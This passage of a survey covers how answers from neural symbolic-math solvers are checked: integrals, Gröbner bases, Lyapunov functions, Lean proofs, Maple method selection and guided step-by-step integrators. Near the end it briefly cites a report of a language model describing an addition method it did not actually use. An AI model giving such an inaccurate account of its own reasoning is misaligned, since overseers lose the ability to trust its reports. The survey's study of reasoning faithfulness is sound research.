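The answer's derivative equals the integrand. At x = 3, however, the cosine is negative, so the logarithm is undefined in real arithmetic, even though the integrand is defined there. Replacing cos(x) with |cos(x)| would fix this. SymPy allows complex logarithms, so it would accept the original answer.

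The most serious errors occur when a formula jumps. The function 1/(2 + cos(x)) is smooth and positive everywhere. One formula for its integral is

(2/√3) tan⁻¹(tan(x/2)/√3),

and its derivative is correct wherever the formula is defined. But tan(x/2) is undefined at x = π, and the formula drops suddenly as x passes that point. Someone who used it to find the area under the curve from 0 to 2π would subtract 0 from 0 and get 0. The true area is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. A checker could catch this by comparing the formula with a numerical estimate of the area over several intervals, which the derivative test doesn't do.

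### Tasks whose answers are easier or harder to check

Some answers are much easier to check than integrals. Kera and colleagues trained a network to factorize products of two to five different primes below 100. Given 108,606,433, it should write 13, 37, 43, 59 and 89. The network was right only 74.5% of the time, but anyone can find its mistakes by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. Multiplying a matrix by its proposed inverse likewise shows whether the inverse is correct, whereas the matrix's condition number only predicts whether it is likely to be.

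For other tasks, the easy test checks only part of an answer's correctness. When Charton's base-10 network gave 10 as the greatest common divisor of 60 and 90, dividing both numbers by 10 would have confirmed that it was a common divisor, but not that it was the greatest. Here the rest is also easy to check, because Euclid's algorithm computes the greatest common divisor quickly.

With Gröbner bases, which replace a system of polynomials with a more convenient one, the missing part is hard. A correct answer has to meet three conditions:

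1. The proposed set is a Gröbner basis. To test this, a program combines each pair of polynomials so that their leading terms cancel, then divides the result by the set. The remainder must be zero every time.
2. Every original polynomial is a combination of the proposed ones, with polynomials as multipliers. Once the first condition holds, dividing by the proposed set settles this.
3. Every proposed polynomial is a combination of the original ones.

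The first two conditions are easy to test, but they can hold for a wrong answer. For example, the system x² − 1 = 0 and xy − 1 = 0 has the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a correct basis is x − y and y² − 1. If a network answers x − 1 and y − 1, its answer is a Gröbner basis and both original polynomials are combinations of it, but the solution (−1, −1) is lost. The single polynomial 1 also passes both tests for any system, although it would mean that the system has no solutions.

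Testing the third condition generally means finding the multipliers or computing a Gröbner basis of the original system, which is the job the network was supposed to do. In this example, the multipliers for x − y are short:

x − y = y(x² − 1) − x(xy − 1).

Checking that each polynomial in a proposed Gröbner basis is a combination of the original polynomials would be easy if the network also supplied the coefficients, which are themselves polynomials. For larger systems, though, these coefficients can be far longer than the basis itself. Shafiq and colleagues call for new computer algebra research on checking these answers more efficiently.

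Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments because backward generation gives them the correct basis in advance. *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) shows wrong answers that look very similar to the right ones. In one case the correct basis was x₀ − 9 and x₁, and the network output x₀ − 9 and x₁ − 7. The second condition would catch this mistake, because the only solution is (9, 0) for the correct basis and (9, 7) for the network's answer. The network also gave correct bases for some systems on which the exact method timed out. A network would be most useful for such systems, but a user without the reference answer would also have the most trouble checking its output there.

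### Lyapunov functions

In *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024), the answer is itself a certificate. The problem starts with a system x′ = f(x) that is at rest at the origin. The system is stable if solutions that start close enough to the origin stay close to it forever. Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system is stable if there is a function V, now named after him, that

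- is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else,
- grows without limit far from the origin, and
- never increases along a solution, which means that ∇V · f ≤ 0, where ∇V is the vector of V's derivatives.

V works like a stock of energy that the system can lose but not gain. No general method for finding one exists.

Alfarano and colleagues generated their main training data backward. They drew a suitable V and built a system for which it works. The simplest choice is f = −∇V, but recovering V from that system would just be integration. They therefore multiplied the components of −∇V by random functions that are never negative, and added terms perpendicular to ∇V, which do not affect ∇V · f. For V = x² + y², one possible system is

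x′ = −2x − y,  y′ = −2y + x.

Here the −2x and −2y come from −∇V, while (−y, x) is the perpendicular part. Multiplying out gives ∇V · f = −4x² − 4y², which is never positive.

The researchers also had to keep clues to the answer out of the problem. Scaling the perpendicular vectors to length 1 would have put the length of ∇V in the denominators, and the network could have used it to work out V. So they left the vectors unscaled, and they simplified the resulting system to hide other traces of how they had made it.

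A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so comparing an answer with the reference would be nearly useless. For polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues used a program that tries to write both −∇V · f and V minus a small positive polynomial as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The method can miss correct answers because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

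For other systems, they searched numerically for points that violate the conditions. They also used a solver that works with intervals of values instead of single points, so it can rule out violations throughout a region. However, its guarantee covers only a chosen ball around the origin, while the task was to find functions that work everywhere. Checking a ball also can't confirm that a function grows without limit.

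To see how often the checkers gave up, the researchers ran them on functions that were correct by construction:

| Checker | Time limit | Confirmed (%) | No answer (%) | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval solver | 10 minutes | 82.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Interval solver | 60 minutes | 94.1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 10 minutes | 89.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 60 minutes | 95.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

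Neither checker rejected a correct function, but both sometimes ran out of time. Alfarano and colleagues counted unanswered checks as failures, so their accuracies may be too low. Welleck and colleagues did the opposite. The test included no wrong functions, so it doesn't show how often the checkers would accept one.

A network trained on backward polynomial systems found valid Lyapunov functions for 73% of systems from a forward generator. Adding 300 solved examples of an easier, related problem to its million training examples raised this to 83%. The best network found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems of two to five equations, after clearly unstable systems were removed. A conventional sum-of-squares solver found one for 0.7% of these systems, and the best of three other learning-based tools found one for 2.1%. The best network also found one for 12.7% of random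 non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm exists.

These percentages are low partly because many of the systems may not be stable. A low success rate also matters less when a program can check the answers, since each confirmed function is a new result and failures waste only time. On random polynomial systems, producing and checking an answer took an average of 2.6 seconds with one candidate and 13.9 seconds with 50, while the conventional solver took 935 seconds.

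Checked answers can also improve the network. When Alfarano and colleagues added 1,000 confirmed functions to the training data, the success rate on new random systems of two to five equations rose from 9.6% to 11.9%. Adding 5,000 did not raise this rate further, and it lowered accuracy on forward-generated systems.

### Formal proof

All these checks require trust in a large program, such as SymPy or a numerical solver. The strongest alternative is a proof in a system such as Lean. *Construction-Verification* (2026) contrasts computer algebra systems, which compute, with Lean, which verifies that each step of a derivation follows from the axioms of mathematics. A small part of Lean, its kernel, checks the finished proof in the same way whether a person, a program or a network found it.

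Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, describes a tool that does the first half of the work for an integral. Given a function, it returns the derivative, conditions under which the derivative is valid, and a proof that the kernel has checked. It works from the outermost operation inward, looking up a theorem from Lean's mathematical library at each step. For log(3/x), it applies the rule for logarithms and then the rule for quotients, which gives

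((0 · x − 3 · 1)/x²) / (3/x),

on the conditions that x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0. On those conditions, this equals −1/x.

Shahin tested the tool on 500 random functions built from powers of x, integers, arithmetic, logarithms, sines, cosines and tangents. It succeeded on all of them, taking a median of 0.18 seconds and at most 1.9 seconds. Similar tools exist for the proof systems HOL4, Isabelle and Coq.

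Certifying an integral still requires a proof that this derivative equals the integrand. For log(3/x), that means simplifying the quotient above to −1/x, which is easy. In general, the proof requires the same zero test as before, and Richardson's theorem applies to Lean as much as to SymPy. A formal check may therefore fail to confirm a correct answer, but it can't confirm a false statement if the kernel and the axioms are sound.

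The formal statement may still differ from what the user meant. For example, Lean defines x/0 as 0 and the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value. With that definition of the logarithm, the network's answer containing log(cos(x)) is valid wherever cos(x) is not zero, while in ordinary real arithmetic it is defined only where cos(x) is positive.

The conditions can also be impossible to satisfy. One of Shahin's random functions contained the factor 84 + (−84), which is zero, and the conditions for its derivative required a product containing this factor to be non-zero. The resulting theorem is true but covers no values of x. Shahin suggests simplifying the conditions and rejecting results whose conditions can never hold, or adding a proof that at least one value satisfies them.

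*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) lists two machine-checked antiderivatives among its Lean theorems, named for the inverse and the logarithm. If a tool like Shahin's were combined with a trained integrator, the network could propose an answer and Lean could certify it. Each certificate would also include the conditions under which the formula is valid, which a simple comparison in SymPy doesn't provide.

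### After an answer passes

Even a formal proof shows only that the answer is correct, not how the network found it. The proof that √(x² + 1) is an integral of x/√(x² + 1) is the same whether the network recognized a derivative or just deleted two tokens.

The network succeeded on −103 but failed on −104, so a correct answer to one problem does not guarantee a correct answer to the next. This is mainly an inconvenience for someone who checks every answer. It matters more to someone who checks a sample and trusts the rest, because they can only estimate how often the network is right on problems drawn in the same way. Predicting its answer to a particular new problem would require knowing something about how it works.

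## Solvers whose steps can be read

A network can choose a method or the next step and leave the mathematics to exact software, instead of writing the answer itself. A bad choice wastes time and may leave the software without an answer, but it can't make an answer wrong. The user can also see which steps led to the result.

### Choosing among Maple's methods

Maple's integration command tries its methods in a fixed order and returns the first answer it gets. Several methods often succeed on the same problem, and their answers can look different. For the integral of sin(x), some give −cos(x), one gives −cos(x) − 1, and another gives −2/(1 + tan²(x/2)). All are correct, because they differ only by a constant.

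In *Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2024) trained networks to predict which of 12 integration methods would give the most compact answer. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a TreeLSTM, which combines information from an operator's operands at each node of the expression tree. On 25,000 new problems from the same five generators as the training data, the TreeLSTM's choice gave the most compact answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for Maple's fixed order and 56.8% for the LSTM.

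The TreeLSTM's lead over Maple's order almost disappeared on 7,413 problems from Maple's own test suite. The TreeLSTM alone found the most compact answer on 633 problems, and Maple's order alone did so on 578. When answers up to 5% or 10% larger also counted as successes, Maple's order did better than the TreeLSTM.

Barket and colleagues replaced all but the smallest integers in their networks' input with placeholders that show only how many digits each integer has, because coefficients rarely affect which method is best. Small exponents do matter, since x + 1 and (x + 1)⁻¹ need different treatment. Maple does the arithmetic, so the wrong coefficients that Welleck and colleagues found in end-to-end answers can't arise here.

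### Predicting whether a method will work

Some of Maple's integration methods take a long time to fail. Before trying one, Maple may run a quick check, called a guard, to decide whether it is worthwhile. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* describes small transformers that make this decision, one for each method, trained on 1.5 million integrands.

Seven methods had no guard, so Maple always tried them when it reached them. Depending on the method, trying it was right for 28% to 89% of the 60,000 test problems, while the transformers were right for 93% to 98%. The transformers also did better than the four existing guards. In this table, precision is the percentage of "yes" predictions for which the method worked.

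| Method | Accuracy, transformer | Accuracy, guard | Precision, transformer | Precision, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | 98.2 | 67.6 | 92.2 | 15.9 |
| MeijerG | 96.8 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 57.8 |
| Pseudo-elliptic | 99.3 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
| Gosper | 94.0 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 80.2 |

The pseudo-elliptic guard let through about 49 problems for every one that the method could solve.

The guards still run much faster than a transformer, taking only about a millionth of a second, and for some of them a "no" proves that the method will fail. A transformer's "no" can be wrong, in which case Maple would skip a method that works. The paper suggests trying the skipped methods at the end if nothing else succeeds. It leaves measuring the total time saved to future work. All its test problems came from the same generators as the training data.

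### Ranking the methods

The tree-based system that Barket and colleagues published in 2025 combines the two tasks. Its first stage predicts which of 13 methods will succeed, and its second stage ranks them by the expected size of their answers. The second stage learns from pairs of methods that both solve the same problem. If method i gives a smaller answer than method j, the training loss for the pair is proportional to

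log(1 + e^(pᵢ − pⱼ)),

where p is the network's score for a method and lower scores are better. Pairs near the top of the ranking count for more. A network trained only to name the best method treats every other method as equally wrong, whereas this one also learns that a close second is better than the worst.

Ranking the methods made the choice more reliable on independent problems. The best network, a transformer with tree positions, picked an optimal method for 73% of the problems in Maple's test suite. Its answers were at most 10% larger than the smallest available in 80.4% of cases, 17 percentage points better than Maple's fixed order. Of the problems where the network did not pick an optimal method, 57% contained letters for constants, which the training data lacked.

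The first stage mainly saves time. On 50,000 elementary test problems, it lowered the average number of methods tried from 1.88 to 1.15. It sometimes rejected the best method, so the share of optimal answers also fell, from 89.6% to 87.8%.

For r²cos²(x) + r²sin²(x), a disguised constant much like Davis's example, Maple's order gives

r²(cos(x)sin(x)/2 + x/2) + r²(−cos(x)sin(x)/2 + x/2),

while the network's choice gives r²x. But compact answers aren't always easier to read. For sin(log(x))/x, Maple's order gives −cos(log(x)), and the network's choice gives −xⁱ/2 − 1/(2xⁱ), where i is the square root of −1. The second answer takes up less space in Maple's internal format, which is what the researchers had trained the network to minimise.

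### What attribution revealed

The name of a method doesn't explain why a network chose it. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* looked for reasons with layer integrated gradients, an attribution method. It starts from a neutral baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. The score for entry i of the input is

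(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output. Together the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the prediction. Since there is nothing halfway between the tokens sin and cos, the method moves the vectors that represent the tokens in the network's first layer and computes a score for each token from those. The researchers approximated the integral in 50 steps.

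In the transformer for Maple's Risch method, the token abs, for absolute value, counted against the method in every sample the researchers examined, usually by a large amount. It also had the most negative score of any token when they combined all the test problems containing it. Experts found this reasonable, because the Risch algorithm is meant for elementary functions and nobody has proved that it works when the absolute value is among them. Maple's own check had no test for abs, which would be easy to add. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Risch method had a check at all, but either way Maple was starting a long calculation on integrands outside the algorithm's proven range.

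A count of how often the Risch method fails on integrands with absolute values might have revealed the same gap without attribution. The other scores mostly failed to explain the predictions, according to Shafiq and colleagues, who think that combinations of tokens matter more than single ones. The sequences

× x cos pow x 2 and × x pow cos x 2

contain the same six tokens. The first is x cos(x²), which a substitution solves, and the second is x cos²(x), which calls for integration by parts.

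A score for each token can't show that two tokens affect the output only in combination. Suppose a network's output is a × b, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. It gives the same scores if the output is (a + b)/2, although in the first case raising one input alone has no effect.

### One rule at a time

A method such as Risch's is still a long calculation, but other systems break integration into steps that a student would recognise. In *SIRD*, Sharma, Nagpal and Balın (2023) ran SymPy's step-by-step integrator on Lample and Charton's forward problems and recorded the rule it applied at each step. This gave them 2 million pairs, each made up of a function and one of 24 rules.

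For the integrand exp(tan⁻¹(x))/(1 + x²), the record includes both the rule, substitution, and the expression to substitute, u = exp(tan⁻¹(x)). The derivative of u is the integrand, so the integral becomes ∫ 1 du, which is u.

SymPy normally tries its rules in a fixed order and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. In the guided version, a transformer ranks the rules at every step. On forward test problems, the search explored an average of 16.7 branches instead of 94.2. The average time fell by a smaller factor, from 0.48 to 0.21 seconds, probably because running the network makes each branch slower.

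The transformer predicted the recorded rule 82.9% of the time, but much of that came from easy cases such as sums, where it was right 99.99% of the time. It was right for only 57.4% of substitutions and 66.8% of integrations by parts. These figures may underestimate how often it chose a valid rule, because several rules can be valid at one step and the data contains only one of them.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the guided search with Lample and Charton's end-to-end network on 7,000 forward problems. The guided search solved 95.93%, SymPy's original search 95.47%, and the network 97.38%. They had removed problems with hyperbolic functions because SymPy's step-by-step integrator can't handle them, so the network's lead would probably have been larger on the full test set.

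AlphaIntegrator, by Ünsal and colleagues, uses a purpose-built engine. At each step, its network writes the part of the expression to change, the action to take and any details the action needs. Given

∫ x(4x + log(x) − 2) dx,

it can propose the substitution y = log(x). The engine replaces x with eʸ and dx with eʸ dy, and returns

∫ (y + 4eʸ − 2)e²ʸ dy

to the network for the next step. If a proposed action is invalid, the engine doesn't change the expression.

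The network has only 10 million parameters and was trained on solutions from SymPy's step-by-step integrator. It solved 87.3% of 10,000 new problems, compared with SymPy's 83.3%, and explored about half as many expressions per solved problem. Some of its solutions exposed gaps in SymPy, and because the steps are readable, a developer can see which rule is missing. For cos(2x)tan(x), for example, SymPy rewrites cos(2x) as cos²(x) − sin²(x) but does not simplify cos²(x)tan(x) to sin(x)cos(x).

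Leaving the arithmetic to the engine also makes the system less brittle. When the researchers multiplied solved integrands by whole numbers, AlphaIntegrator failed on 0.1% of them. In a similar test, though with larger multipliers, all ten candidates from Lample and Charton's network were wrong in 5.8% of cases.

### Guiding an algorithm for polynomials

The same division of labour works outside calculus. *Computational Algebra with Attention* (Kera, Pelleriti et al., 2025) uses a transformer to speed up the computation of border bases, which generalise Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. The exact algorithm multiplies each of its polynomials by each variable, simplifies the products using the polynomials it already has, and keeps whatever is new. Most products simplify to zero, so the work on them is wasted.

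Suppose the system is x − 1 = 0 and x² + y² − 1 = 0. Multiplying the first polynomial by x gives x² − x, and subtracting the second leaves a new polynomial, −x − y² + 1. Multiplying x − 1 by y gives another useful polynomial, xy − y. The ordinary algorithm tries 12 products over two rounds but needs only these two.

Kera and colleagues let the transformer pick which products to try at most five times, near the end of the computation, where the algorithm spends most of its time. The ordinary algorithm then takes over, and they proved that the procedure always finishes with a correct basis. By contrast, when a network writes a Gröbner basis directly, checking the basis can be as hard as computing it.

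The paper reports speed-ups of up to 3.5 times, but this figure refers to the reduction in wasted products. With five variables and coefficients modulo 31, the transformer cut the average number of wasted products from 1,324 to 361 and the running time from 7.60 to 2.58 seconds, about threefold. The paper also introduces a faster linear algebra routine, which saved more time than the transformer, cutting the running time to 0.88 seconds by itself. Adding the transformer to this routine reduced the time to 0.60 seconds, but made no difference for systems with three or four variables. Without the new routine, the transformer made the algorithm up to 1.8 times faster on systems of higher degree than the training examples.

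### Language models that write their own steps

General language models also write readable steps, but usually no exact software carries them out. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) reproduces an attempt by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at

∫₁^∞ dx / (e^(x+1) + e^(3−x)).

The model made a substitution, added two copies of the integral and wrote that the combined integrand equals 1. It then got "∞ − 1", treated this as 1 and concluded that the integral is ½. The denominator equals 2e²cosh(x − 1), so the correct answer is π/(4e²), or about 0.106. A reader can find the false steps, but the system did nothing to prevent them.

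Ünsal and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 of their test problems, and it solved 65.5%. When it failed, it usually had the right method but made mistakes with signs or arithmetic. Lample and Charton's network often failed similarly, giving answers with the right functions but wrong numbers.

Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. The Ramanujan Machine group, which built the ASyMOB test, reports that running code improved some weaker models' results on altered problems by more than 30%, while the strongest models gained little. On some integrals, language models and computer algebra systems each failed alone, but a language model could simplify the integral enough for the software to finish.

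Systems published in 2026 build in this cooperation. In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) connect a language model and a computer algebra system in a loop of proposing, checking and revising, which they tested on 1,500 hard integrals. In *SPL* (2026), which is closer to AlphaIntegrator, a language model names each operation, SymPy or another exact program carries it out, and the model then describes the resulting chain of operations. Its test with ten models and 20 problems measured only whether a model produced a complete response, not whether the mathematics was correct.

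### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

When a language model writes steps before its answer, those steps become part of its input, so they can influence what follows. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of how strong this influence is in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They put up to 20 problems in one prompt, using only problems that the model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone. One of their eight collections contained 1,000 indefinite integrals.

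The more problems a prompt contained, the less the models wrote about each. The length per problem was roughly proportional to kᵐ, where k is the number of problems and m was typically about −0.54. With ten problems, each would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. Accuracy fell on the integrals and on most of the other collections. It fell most on problems for which the model had written long solutions when it saw them alone. On the rest, the model could write much less without becoming less accurate. Li and colleagues used this difference to group problems, which cut the total number of tokens by 43% on average with no loss of accuracy.

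A written derivation can therefore contain a lot that the model doesn't need, alongside steps that it does. The experiment doesn't identify which steps the model needs, and it can't show what the network computes between written lines.

More direct evidence comes from arithmetic. Shafiq and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a language model added whole numbers by an unusual internal method but did not describe that method when asked how it had added them. The model gave that explanation on request, though, and steps written before an answer may be more closely tied to the answer. Researchers could test this for integrals by changing a coefficient in a written step and checking whether the final answer changes to match.

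### What each design gives up

| Design | Correctness | Speed | Coverage | What a user can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | Needs an outside check | Usually under a second | Not limited to known rules, but weak on unfamiliar problems | The answer |
| Method selection in Maple | As reliable as Maple | Fewer failed attempts, total saving unknown | Whatever Maple's methods can solve | The chosen method |
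| Step-by-step integrator | As reliable as the engine | About twice as fast as unguided SymPy | Limited to the engine's rules | Every rule applied |
| Language model alone | Needs an outside check | Depends on how much it writes | Very broad | Steps that may be wrong |

Readable steps show which rules a network chose but not why it chose them, as Shafiq and colleagues point out about Sharma's integrator. In the example with exp(tan⁻¹(x)), the steps prove that the answer is right, but the network may have chosen substitution either because it recognised a derivative or because exp followed by tan⁻¹ usually went with substitution in its training data. An end-to-end solver has the same ambiguity, but here it affects only the choice of step.

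Symbolica, a computer algebra library, uses more than 7,000 hand-written rules to compute integrals and can return the steps it took. The program's code determines when each rule applies, so a developer can trace every choice.

A trained step-by-step integrator should still be easier to analyse than an end-to-end one. Sharma and colleagues' system outputs the name of the rule as a single token with 24 possible values. Most circuit-finding methods can handle this kind of output, but nobody appears to have tried them on this network.
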